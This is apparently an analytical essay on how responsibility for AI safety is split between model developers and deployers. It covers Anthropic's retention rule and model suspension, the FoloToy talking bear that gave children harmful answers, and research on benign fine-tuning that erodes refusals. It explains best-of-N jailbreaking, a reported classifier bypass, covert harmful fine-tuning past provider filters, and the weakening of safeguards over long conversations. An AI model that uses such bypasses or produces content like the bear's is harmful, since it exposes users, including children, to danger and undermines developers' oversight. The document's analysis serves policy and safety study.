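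Without a specification, the parties can disagree about whether a component has failed. If the developer's model responds well to despair in 97 of 100 test conversations, the developer may consider that a good result while the bank considers the other three a defect. A contract could require a minimum score on an agreed test, which both sides could check. But the score would cover only conversations like those in the test, and not the other kinds that the bank's customers will have.

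The parts also affect each other in ways that are hard to predict. If a bank's system prompt tells the model to be brief and discuss only mortgages, the model may become less likely to respond to a customer's distress. The developer never tested that instruction, and the same instruction may have a different effect on a new version of the model. In cloud security, by contrast, a customer's settings can expose a server to attack, but they do not usually change how the supplier's own components work.

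The cloud model still suits the parts of an AI product that are ordinary software, such as databases, access rights and logs, but it is much less useful for deciding who should fix a problem in the AI's output.

### Anthropic's retention rule

The division of responsibility between developer and host changed on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of approved organisations. Anthropic required every platform to keep the prompts and replies for 30 days. This overrode zero data retention, an arrangement many regulated companies had insisted on, under which a supplier discards each message after processing it.

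Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. If a filter has an independent 99.5% chance of stopping each version, an attacker who sends 500 has about a 92% chance of getting at least one through. A system that judges each message separately and then discards it cannot connect the attempts, but if the messages are kept, the system can find the pattern and the company can block the account.

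Anthropic gives espionage and data extortion as further examples, because an attacker can split a campaign into requests that each look harmless. It says its staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers may read what the automated systems flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it has been flagged or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

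On Bedrock, customers had to agree to have their prompts and replies stored and to let Amazon share them with Anthropic. The June version of AWS's *Data retention* lists only one permitted setting for the two models, which allowed this sharing, so a customer who chose zero retention could not use either model. AWS warned in its launch announcement that the data of customers who opted in "will leave AWS's data and security boundary".

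For many customers, that boundary was the reason to use Bedrock. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher writing for Securosis, argued that Amazon had sold Bedrock as a neutral intermediary between companies and model developers, and that without this neutrality Bedrock was Anthropic's own service "with fewer features". A company that opted in would have to treat Anthropic as another firm with access to its data, which could mean new contracts and a new legal review of each use. He also worried that American authorities could demand the data from Anthropic.

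InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* included similar complaints from users. One in Germany called the rule a "deal breaker". Another worked with health data, which American law allowed their company to share only under a special agreement. The company had such an agreement with Amazon, but the user did not know whether it could get one with Anthropic.

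Farris accepted that customers are responsible for their own settings under the shared responsibility model, but he complained that Amazon introduced this one without warning. A customer can reasonably be held responsible for a setting only if it knows the setting exists. Anyone with the right access key could turn on sharing for a whole account with a single command, before the customer's security staff had heard of the setting. Amazon gave companies a way to forbid it, but according to Farris it published the instructions only after the launch.

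Amazon and Anthropic also gave different accounts of where the data went. Anthropic said on its support page that data from Bedrock stayed in AWS, while Amazon said that it left AWS. Farris suggested that both could be true if Anthropic's reviewers read data stored on Amazon's systems. But a bank's lawyers could not tell from the two documents who would hold its customers' messages.

### The withdrawal of both models

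Three days after the launch, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the US government had ordered the company to deny access to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off American users too. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, and Anthropic announced the shutdown the same day.

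According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. The fullest explanation comes from Anthropic's own *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

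Anthropic played down the finding. It tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It called the behaviour borderline because it had deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it believed the bypass unlocked only requests of that kind. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but if its tests were sound, the bypass gave an attacker little that other models did not already offer.

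The companies and the government were disagreeing over the missing specification. To the government, the bypass was evidently serious enough to stop access. To Anthropic, it was a small gap of a kind that no developer can completely avoid. Anthropic has since begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for judging such findings. The draft would score a jailbreak on four points:

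- how much capability it adds beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

However severe the failure was, Anthropic fixed it by training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic could apply this system-level mitigation without retraining Fable 5 or asking deployers to do anything. But the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so a deployer might find its coding assistant less useful in July than it was in June.

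The government lifted the controls on 30 June, which the US Commerce Secretary also confirmed (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. Anthropic promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms "as quickly as possible", so their customers had no firm date.

Deployers could not shorten the interruption. A company that had moved a product to Fable 5 in the model's first three days had to switch to another model or suspend the product. Anthropic's older models remained available, so a deployer that had kept its previous version ready could go back to it. On Bedrock, data sharing stayed on after the shutdown for companies that had enabled it for Fable 5, and InfoQ advised them to restore zero retention.

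Unlike Meta with Llama, Anthropic could disable Fable 5 for every customer within hours and restore it with a new safeguard. This control also means a deployer can lose access to its model overnight because the model failed someone else's test.

### Who reads the stored conversations now

Amazon has since changed the rule on Bedrock. According to the current version of AWS's *Data retention*, customers who want to use Fable 5 must let Amazon keep their prompts and the model's replies for up to 30 days, and Amazon staff may review them. Amazon no longer shares this content with Anthropic, even if a customer chooses the old sharing setting, which still exists.

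This answers the objection about the boundary, but only Anthropic can retrain the model, and it does not receive the conversations that Amazon can now examine. If Amazon's reviewers discover a new jailbreak, they will have to describe it to Anthropic without passing on the customer's messages. That should be possible for a simple trick but harder for an attack spread over hundreds of requests, the kind the retention rule was meant to catch.

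Anthropic has also announced a scheme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it plans to introduce in stages from autumn 2026. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that more than 100 customers, including large American banks, helped design it. Customers will be able to keep the stored conversations in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems will search the data for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or the use of stolen passwords, and send any warnings to the customer.

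Until the scheme is ready, eligible customers may use Fable 5 with zero retention. On Bedrock, this exemption runs until 31 December 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* makes clear that it applies only to storage and review. The classifiers that check messages as they arrive stay on, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption from a customer. The arrangements on Bedrock compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Who stores the conversations | Who reviews what the automated systems flag |
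|---|---|---|
| Rule at launch, June 2026 | Anthropic according to Amazon, AWS according to Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Current rule | AWS | AWS |
| Temporary exemption | No one | No one |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, if it chooses | The customer |

OpenAI is pursuing a similar compromise. *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026) reported in August that the company was testing a system that looks for misuse across related conversations. OpenAI would receive a narrow safety signal without the messages behind it. Customers could store the data themselves or let OpenAI store it under encryption keys they control.

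Anthropic's new scheme moves both the data and the review work to the deployer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a company receiving the warnings needs staff to deal with them. A large bank already has people who investigate suspicious activity, and they may be better than Anthropic's reviewers at telling a stolen account from an employee working late. But a small company may have no one to read the warnings. The scheme also depends on the customer being honest, since a company misusing the model would be the first to learn that the system had detected it.

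## A talking teddy bear built on GPT-4o

Kumma is a stuffed bear that the toymaker FoloToy sells for $99. Two Chinese entrepreneurs, Larry Wang and Guo Xinghua, founded the company in August 2023. According to The Star's *From AI-powered bunnies to ‘live’ figures, startup reinvents smart toys* (2024), they worked with more than a dozen toymakers to build language models into toys. A child holds down a button in the bear's paw and talks. The toy sends the words over the internet to a language model and speaks the reply. In autumn 2025 that model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, unless the owner picked another one on FoloToy's website. FoloToy was a direct customer of OpenAI, so the case mainly concerns one deployer and one developer. Both companies publicly described how they responded after a test went badly.

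### PIRG's test of four toys

On 13 November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, published *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), its yearly report on dangerous toys. Besides the usual lead, magnets and batteries, the report covered four toys with chatbots inside. The researchers bought the teddy bear Kumma, a stuffed rocket called Grok from the company Curio (no relation to xAI's model), a wheeled robot called Miko 3, and Robot MINI, which could not stay online long enough for a full test.

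The researchers posed as a child and set the user's age to five on Grok and Miko 3, but Kumma had no age setting. They asked each toy where to find dangerous household objects and brought up sex, drugs, violence and religion, both early in a conversation and in sessions of ten minutes to an hour. They tested longer sessions because chatbots' safeguards often weaken as a conversation goes on, which OpenAI had acknowledged about its own models in August 2025. The researchers also looked at privacy, parental controls and features that discourage a child from putting the toy away.

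Kumma, which ran on GPT-4o, did worst. It told the testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. When asked about knives, it mentioned a kitchen drawer and a knife block, and advised asking an adult for help. In short exchanges about sex or drugs, the bear usually gave a little information and changed the subject. In long ones, it discussed sexual practices in detail and brought up some that the tester had not mentioned, including teacher-student roleplay.

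The instructions for lighting a match came from Mistral Large, a model made by the French developer Mistral, after the testers switched Kumma to it. The bear said that matches are for grown-ups, then described the steps in order. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* also attributes the answers about where to find knives and pills to Mistral, but PIRG's own report attributes them to GPT-4o. Which model gave an answer affects who can fix it, because changes to OpenAI's models cannot change Mistral's answers. Only FoloToy could filter the output of every model it offered.

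The other two working toys were more cautious. Grok refused to answer most questions about dangerous objects, even in long conversations, although it did suggest looking in a kitchen drawer for plastic bags. Miko 3 said where to find plastic bags and matches. In its normal mode it didn't remember earlier questions, so it was a dull companion, but its safeguards couldn't weaken over a long conversation.

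At least three of the four toys seemed to rely partly on OpenAI's models. If Curio's rocket, Grok, was one of them, much of the difference between it and FoloToy's bear probably came from work that Curio had done and FoloToy had not. Curio names OpenAI and Perplexity among the companies that may receive a child's data, but it does not disclose which model produces the toy's replies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

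Murray and colleagues gave examples but did not count how often each toy failed, and they noted that the same question could get a different answer the next time. Their work therefore shows what Kumma could produce, but not how often a child would hear it. They accepted that a small child is unlikely to bring up sexual fetishes. However, a four-year-old could ask the question about knives in the same words they used.

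### A suspension and a week of repairs

OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after the report appeared, according to Harding (2025) in *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. "We suspended this developer for violating our policies," OpenAI told Veltman (2025) in *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn*, using "developer", as Meta does, for a company that builds on its models. The policies forbid any use of OpenAI's services to exploit, endanger or sexualise people under 18.

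FoloToy stopped selling Kumma and announced an audit. Mashable's *The ChatGPT-powered teddy bear is officially on ice* (2025) quotes FoloToy's marketing director, Hugo Wu, as saying the audit would cover the model's safety, the content filters, data protection and the safeguards for children. The company soon extended the audit and the halt in sales to its other AI toys. Less than two weeks after the suspension, it put the toys back on sale, following what it called a "full week of rigorous review". It said it had upgraded its content moderation and added safety rules through its cloud system.

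Cross, one of the PIRG researchers, tested Kumma again in December, and the bear now deflected her original questions about sexual fetishes and lighting a match. Mashable's *ChatGPT in children’s toys* (2026) quotes her describing this as "kind of the bare minimum". Repeating the questions is a fair check that FoloToy had dealt with the published examples, but a company can pass it by blocking a handful of words. A better retest would include questions FoloToy had never seen.

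FoloToy seems to have dropped GPT-4o when it tightened its own rules, so nobody outside the company can tell which change improved the answers. If most of the improvement came from a new model, the improvement could disappear when an owner selects a different model or FoloToy changes supplier.

### Which model answered after the suspension

When Kumma went back on sale, the models owners could choose from included two versions of GPT-5.1, then OpenAI's newest model. Landymore took this as a sign that OpenAI had restored access, although neither company answered his questions. Other press reports named Coze, a chatbot platform from the Chinese company ByteDance, as the bear's new supplier. Particle.news' *AI Teddy Bear Returns to Sale as Confusion Grows* described the conflicting accounts without resolving them. Both could be true, since the default model could have come from one supplier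 and the alternatives from another.

OpenAI told Mashable in January 2026 that it had not reversed FoloToy's suspension, but did not explain how its models could appear on the menu. Two months later, it told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked. FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1 at the time.

The denials are good evidence about the account that OpenAI closed, but weaker evidence about other routes to the same models. Landymore, in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, raises the possibility that FoloToy opened a new account under another name, or that it was not using GPT-5.1 at all. FoloToy could also have bought access through an intermediary, such as a host that resells OpenAI's models. A model's name on a menu is weak evidence that the toy uses that model, because a toymaker has a commercial reason to display a famous name. OpenAI probably kept the suspension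 in force, but which model the bear used remains unknown.

OpenAI's contract makes such questions harder for outsiders to answer. By January it no longer allowed customers to disclose publicly that a product used its technology unless they had written permission. Confusingly, it let customers of its developer platform name the specific model. Cross objected that parents and regulators need to know what is inside a toy, and that she cannot connect failures in different toys without knowing which ones share a model.

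### What a suspension can repair

One advantage of a suspension over a traditional toy recall is that it takes effect even if families never hear of it or send the toy back. Kumma needs an online model for every reply, so when OpenAI suspends the account, every bear that depends on it loses access to OpenAI's models, including bears already in homes.

Suspending a customer does not correct the behaviour that led to the suspension. FoloToy could move to another supplier within days, and its toy's instructions for lighting matches had never depended on OpenAI. Other toymakers kept using the same models. In December, PIRG reported that the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, a toy for children aged three and up, also discussed sexual fetishes. Landymore notes in *Another AI-Powered Children’s Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations* that the bunny took about twenty minutes to reach the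 subject, compared with ten for Kumma. Alilo advertised the toy as running on GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family as Kumma's.

OpenAI could not simply repeat the remedy, because a developer can suspend only an account it can identify. It told Harding that it had no direct relationship with Alilo, had seen no traffic from the company's internet domain, and was investigating. Either Alilo's advertising was wrong or its requests reached OpenAI under somebody else's name.

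### The repairs that each company could have made

| Possible repair | Who controlled it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining GPT-4o | OpenAI | OpenAI announced no retraining in response to Kumma |
| Moderation tools | OpenAI offered them; FoloToy could decline | FoloToy declined them and used its own system |
| Monitoring of customers' traffic | OpenAI | In operation, but the known suspension followed PIRG's report |
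| Suspension | OpenAI | Used within about a day |
| Checks on new customers | OpenAI | No substantive questions when PIRG signed up in 2026 |
| Instructions and filters | FoloToy | Tightened during the audit |
| Choice of model | FoloToy | GPT-4o apparently dropped; accounts of its replacement conflict |
| Age setting and time limits | FoloToy | Absent in November; not among the changes FoloToy announced |
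| Withdrawal from sale | FoloToy | Used for about a week |

Retraining GPT-4o would have been an expensive way to fix the sexual content. Adults may legitimately ask the same questions, and the model cannot detect that the speaker is five. FoloToy knew it was selling a teddy bear and could have said so in the system prompt. By contrast, the tendency of safeguards to weaken in long conversations affects every product built on the model, and OpenAI already knew about it. FoloToy could work around the problem by restarting the conversation every few minutes, much as Miko 3 did, but only OpenAI could reduce it in the model itself.

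OpenAI gives its customers free moderation tools, but FoloToy told PIRG that it had developed its own instead of using them. That is reasonable for a toymaker if its own filter is stricter, since a general-purpose filter would probably pass a polite sentence about a knife block. In November, however, FoloToy's filter let through detailed sexual content, which general filters are designed to catch, so a second filter might have caught some of it. Murray and colleagues could not establish whether OpenAI required anyone to use its tools.

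OpenAI also runs classifiers over its customers' traffic to detect harm to minors, but PIRG's testers held conversations of up to an hour and nothing stopped them. OpenAI has not said whether the classifiers missed these conversations or flagged them for later review. Such conversations are hard to detect because a discussion of sex looks similar whether it comes from a teddy bear or an adult's health app. The classifiers would work better if OpenAI knew which accounts belonged to children's products.

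FoloToy was responsible for fixing the missing age setting. It sells the same bear to toddlers and twelve-year-olds, so without that setting it has to choose which child the answers should suit. Parents could enter some information about their child on FoloToy's website, but in PIRG's tests this had no clear effect on the answers. FoloToy also promised on its site that parents could monitor their child's experience, but the testers found no way to do so. The company has since changed the website to ask for parental consent before collecting a child's data.

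### Signing up as a toymaker

In March 2026 PIRG researchers applied for developer access at OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic to test how the companies vet developers before giving them access to their models. The first four asked "no substantive vetting questions" and required little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the researchers planned to build and whether it was for minors.

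The researchers then built a chatbot that behaved like an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* identifies the three as Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's. So the one company that asked about children did not stop them from building the chatbot. NBC News also found that Anthropic requires organisations to accept additional terms for products that minors will use, but never showed these terms to applicants who signed up as individuals.

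A question at sign-up is easy to answer falsely, and a company that OpenAI has suspended has a strong reason to lie. Still, honest applicants learn from the question that special rules exist, and the developer gets a list of accounts to watch more closely. Cross told Landymore that in the developers' place she would want at least a list of everyone who had said they were making a product for children. Such a list would be easy to keep, and without one OpenAI had to learn about Kumma from a consumer group.

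Colleen Chien, a law professor at Berkeley, proposed to Mashable a stricter arrangement in which a developer could accept customers in sensitive fields only as vetted partners, who would first complete training or certification and agree to tighter contracts. If a developer relies on suspensions instead, she said, "the damage has already been done". OpenAI already does something similar for its larger customers, who discuss deployment and safety with its sales team. A start-up that signs up with a credit card is less likely to get that help, although it probably needs it more.

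Open sign-up let PIRG build a fake bear, but it also lets a student build a reading tutor in an afternoon. Reviewing every applicant would slow down thousands of harmless projects. A developer could limit the delay by reviewing only applicants who declare a product for children, then using its classifiers to look for undeclared children's products. PIRG's survey of online shops suggests that some exist. It counted more than 20 toys advertised as using OpenAI's models and five advertised as using Google's. Some listings misspelled the product names or claimed both suppliers, so the true numbers are uncertain.

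### Different ages for the chatbot and the toy

The developers' age limits for their own chatbots are stricter than most of the rules they set for toys.

| Developer | Its own chatbot | Products that others build on its models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 and over | Products for younger children allowed, with parental consent and protection from unsuitable content |
| Google | 13 and over | No products aimed at under-18s or likely to attract them |
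| Anthropic | 18 and over | Products for minors allowed, with safeguards suited to their age and a notice that the product uses AI |
| xAI | 13 and over | The ban on under-13s does not appear in the terms for businesses |

Meta also bars children under 13 from its chatbots. Google is the exception in the table because its rule for other companies' products is stricter than its rule for its own. If the claims that five toys ran on Gemini were true, those toys would break the stricter rule. Google did not reply to NBC News' questions about them.

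OpenAI's position is harder to follow because it confirmed to PIRG in 2025 that nobody under 13 may use its models, but in the same exchange pointed to policies that require toymakers to "keep minors safe". A four-year-old who talks to a bear that runs on GPT-4o is using, in the ordinary sense of the word, an OpenAI model. OpenAI's partnership with Mattel, the maker of Barbie, began more cautiously, with both companies saying that their first products would not be for children under 13.

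There is a reasonable case for two sets of rules. ChatGPT will discuss nearly anything with anyone, while a toymaker knows who will be listening and can restrict its product to stories and counting games. On this view, ChatGPT's age limit is meant for one general product, and a better-designed product can safely have a lower limit. Grok's performance in November gives this argument some support.

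Cross finds it odd that companies that have not released a version of their chatbots for young children let anyone with a credit card try to build one. OpenAI has far more staff and data for the task than FoloToy. Her objection would be much weaker if the developers tested children's products before approving them, or required an independent test. PIRG has asked toymakers to let outside researchers test their toys before release. Currently, a toymaker may skip the work that justifies the lower age limit, and the model developer may not notice.

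None of the developers that replied to the March report promised any change. OpenAI said it has "strict policies that all developers are required to uphold" and takes action against violations, in almost the same words it had used about Alilo in December. Anthropic pointed to its acceptable use policy and safeguard requirements. xAI, like Google, did not reply to NBC News.

OpenAI told Mashable that its customers are solely responsible for what their products generate. Chien thought OpenAI should keep some liability, because its size and resources make it better at detecting risks to families. Aaron Davis, a lawyer who read the services agreement for Mashable, doubted that a court would enforce all its clauses on liability and publicity. Liability is also uncertain because American product safety law focuses on physical injury, and most of what Kumma said would not physically injure anyone.

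### The response in Washington

American politicians directed most of their questions at the toymakers. On 16 December 2025, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to six of them, including FoloToy, Curio, Miko and Mattel (letter republished by the child advocacy group Fairplay, 2026). In January, a California state senator proposed a four-year ban on selling toys with AI chatbots to anyone under 18. *AI is not a Toy*, by the consumer group Public Citizen, goes further and offers legislators a model bill against all AI toys. A ban would avoid the question of who should fix the toy, but it would also remove products that work well.

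Senators Tammy Duckworth and Kirsten Gillibrand wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, on 12 March 2026 (U.S. Senate, 2026). They urged the agency to act against unfair or deceptive marketing of AI toys, if necessary by asking a court to halt the marketing while a case proceeds. They also asked for investigations under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires companies to obtain a parent's consent before they collect a young child's data. PIRG had found that Kumma started recording without asking for a parent's consent.

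The senators criticised OpenAI in passing, writing that its models "were never designed for children" and questioning its partnership with Mattel. But their specific requests concern what toy companies claim and what data they collect. Even if the agency granted them all, a developer could still sell access to a toymaker without asking what the toymaker plans to build.

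## Fine-tuned models: who restores safety training that a customer has weakened

Many deployers fine-tune the model as well as changing the software around it. Suppose the bank fine-tunes its assistant on 20,000 past chats between staff and mortgage customers, to teach it the bank's products and tone. The assistant then handles mortgages better, but it may also comply with dangerous requests that the original model refused, even though the chats contain nothing harmful. If it does, the bank has weakened the developer's safety training without intending to.

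### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

For each sample conversation, the training software calculates the probability the model assigns to the sample answer, then adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. The same weights produce the model's answers about mortgages and its refusals of harmful requests, so an adjustment that improves the answers can weaken its refusals. Because the bank's samples contain no harmful requests, the training does not correct the model if it stops refusing them.

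Researchers disagree about why refusals are so fragile. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several explanations. Safety training may mainly affect the first few words of a reply. If a model begins with "I can't help", a refusal usually follows, so a small change that makes it more likely to start with an answer can undo the safety training. Refusals may also depend on a small part of the model's weights, or the model may revert towards what it learned in its original training, which used far more text.

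Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, argue that a fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests, but that fine-tuning disrupts the route from recognition to refusal. Using Fisher information, which measures how strongly a model's output responds to small changes in its weights, they found that refusals depend on only a few directions of change in those weights. Fine-tuning on harmless data made the route even more sensitive, mainly in parts of the model close to the output. Their theory would also explain why training on a few safety examples can restore refusals, which would be surprising if the model had forgotten what is harmful.

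The disagreement matters for the cost of a repair. Reconnecting something the model still knows should take much less data than teaching it again.

### The experiments of 2023

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested two models then in wide use. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own service, where a customer uploads data and OpenAI trains the model and keeps the weights. They fine-tuned the other, a small Llama 2 chat model, themselves, using Meta's recommended settings.

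The researchers collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited. They gave each model these requests before and after fine-tuning, with the same system prompt both times so that different instructions could not explain a change in the answers. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). For fine-tuning, they used three public datasets. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains conversations about images. The table gives the share of answers that received a 5.

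| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, training on Alpaca raised the number of requests whose answers got the worst grade from about 18 of 330 to about 105. Most answers still did not get that grade, so the training had weakened the model's refusals but not removed them. Qi and colleagues also showed, on both models, that a customer who wants to remove the refusals can weaken them much further.

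Fine-tuning weakened refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more consistently than other refusals, which is a concern for a bank. Training settings more aggressive than the recommended ones generally made the loss of safety worse. However, the grades count all violations of a policy equally and don't measure how much real harm an answer could do.

### What later studies add

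Both models are long out of date. Qi and colleagues also told OpenAI about their results before publication and thought it might add safeguards, so the percentages describe the service as it was in 2023.

The effect persists, and Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples can make a model's refusals collapse while its general ability declines only mildly. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) extends the finding to models that process sound, which would matter if the bank put its assistant on the telephone.

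Guo and colleagues also tested two training methods that limit the early damage. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, while ASAM favours weights that can shift a little without changing the model's behaviour much. Both protected refusals less well as fine-tuning increased, so a deployer with 20,000 chats can't assume that a method will work just because it worked with a few hundred.

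A developer that offers fine-tuning as a service can inspect the data customers upload, but it would find nothing wrong with the bank's chats. Inspection can also miss data that a customer has designed to do damage. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a 2024 study in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's service to act on harmful instructions. The researchers got past the inspection of training data and the filters on the model's inputs and outputs.

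### Who can notice the change, and who can repair it

The developer tests the model's weights before release. Fine-tuning changes those weights, so the developer's results no longer show how often the bank's assistant will refuse. The bank could repeat the safety tests, but it may see no reason to. It will probably check whether the assistant quotes the right repayment terms, and the assistant will pass because fine-tuning has made it better at quoting them.

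Qi and colleagues say that a company fine-tuning a model to tutor schoolchildren must not rely on the original model's safety. They say it should invest as much in safety as the original developer did, which is a lot to ask of a small company. They also say it was unclear under the law in 2023 whether anyone would be liable for harm done by such a model. If the original model could not have caused the harm without fine-tuning, the customer's change might break the causal link between the developer and the harm.

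The obvious repair is to add harmful requests paired with refusals to the training data. Qi and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Alpaca. Adding 500 examples reduced the share of worst-grade answers from 31.8% to 19.7%, still far above the original 5.5%. With 1,000 examples the share was 22.1%, so doubling the number did not help. The researchers expected an incomplete recovery because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning from human feedback in the original safety training, while the repair only taught the model to imitate sample refusals. Guo and colleagues are more optimistic about how much a few examples can help. The bank can't know in advance which result its model will resemble, so it has to test again after the repair.

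In a fine-tuning service, the developer is better placed to restore weakened safety training. It can add its own safety examples to every customer's data, test the finished model and refuse to release one that fails. With an open-weight model, the deployer has to do all of this itself. A separate guard model helps in both cases, because fine-tuning the main model doesn't change the guard's weights.

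### Three policies for modified models

Williams and colleagues ask what governments should do about companies that modify other companies' models, and they compare three approaches.

A government could directly require those who modify models to register, document their changes, test the modified model, replace safeguards they have altered and report incidents. Similarly, a company that wants to fit new wingtips to a certified aircraft already needs a supplemental certificate, which covers both the part and its effect on the whole aircraft. The strongest objection is that such a law would cover too many companies for a regulator to check them all. Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, which allows modifications, had more than 18,000 customer organisations by late 2023. Many modifiers are small, and some might lack the access or information to find a weakness in somebody else's model.

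Instead, the law could make the original developer limit the risks of modification. Before release, the developer would test what happens when others fine-tune the model, and leave a safety margin for the changes it expects. It could also vet customers, monitor its fine-tuning service and withdraw access when a customer's training has damaged the safeguards. This would keep the number of regulated companies small, but many of the duties are impractical for open-weight models, whose developers cannot see or stop modifications. Even with a closed model, the developer cannot predict every change, and a cautious one might respond by forbidding even useful fine-tuning.

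The lightest approach adds no binding duties. Governments could publish guidance, or clarify how negligence law applies to a company that modifies a model. In the guidance, they could ask developers to supply tests for modified models and to warn customers whose changes seem to have increased the risk. The main weakness is that companies may ignore the guidance. A court can award damages only after someone has been hurt, and the victim would have to prove which company was careless without knowing how either had trained the model.

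Williams and colleagues recommend combining these approaches in stages. Governments should issue guidance now and, when they regulate developers, require them to address the risks of modification. Governments should also watch for harm from modified models and be ready to regulate some modifiers directly. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that verifiable cases of harm are "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is difficult to trace harm to a modification. This scarcity supports their caution about regulating thousands of companies.

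Their sketch of direct regulation would cover a company that modifies an already regulated model if it has knowingly and significantly weakened the safeguards, or has other reasons to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk. The bank in the example meets neither condition because it doesn't know that the refusals have weakened. A warning from the developer would give it such a reason. The proposal therefore covers accidental weakening only if someone tests the modified model and tells the company that changed it.

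### The European one-third criterion

Under the EU's AI Act, the *provider* of a general-purpose model is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The Act does not specify when a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version. The European Commission (2025) says in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* that this happens only if the company significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training computation as an indication of such a change.

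If a modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, it uses as the threshold a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original is a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it is not. The Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has the most advanced capabilities, and that one trained with more than 10²³ is a general-purpose model.

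The bank's project can be compared with this threshold. Suppose it fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters, or weights, and its 20,000 chats average 500 tokens each. A token is a word or part of a word, so the bank has 10 million of them. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter for each token of training:

6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

The threshold, a third of 10²⁵, is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, roughly 800,000 times what the bank's full project uses. The bank would need about 16 billion chats to reach it. With only 100 chats, the number of examples with which Guo and colleagues saw refusals collapse, it would fall short by a factor of about 160 million. The full project falls short of even the lower fallback figure by a factor of about 8,000.

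The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same data takes proportionately more computation. The number of parameters appears in both calculations and cancels out, so the model's size does not explain the gap. Ordinary fine-tuning exceeds the threshold only if it uses about a third as much data as the original training.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies that modify a model become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and presents this as support for innovation. The guidelines describe the one-third computation criterion as mainly meant for the future, when companies may spend more computation on modifying models. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A regulator could also argue that a loss of refusals is itself a significant change in systemic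 risk, regardless of how much computation the modification used, because the guidelines call the one-third figure only indicative. But the FAQ describes that figure as the specific test, and a bank's lawyers would probably rely on that description.

### Responsibility below the threshold

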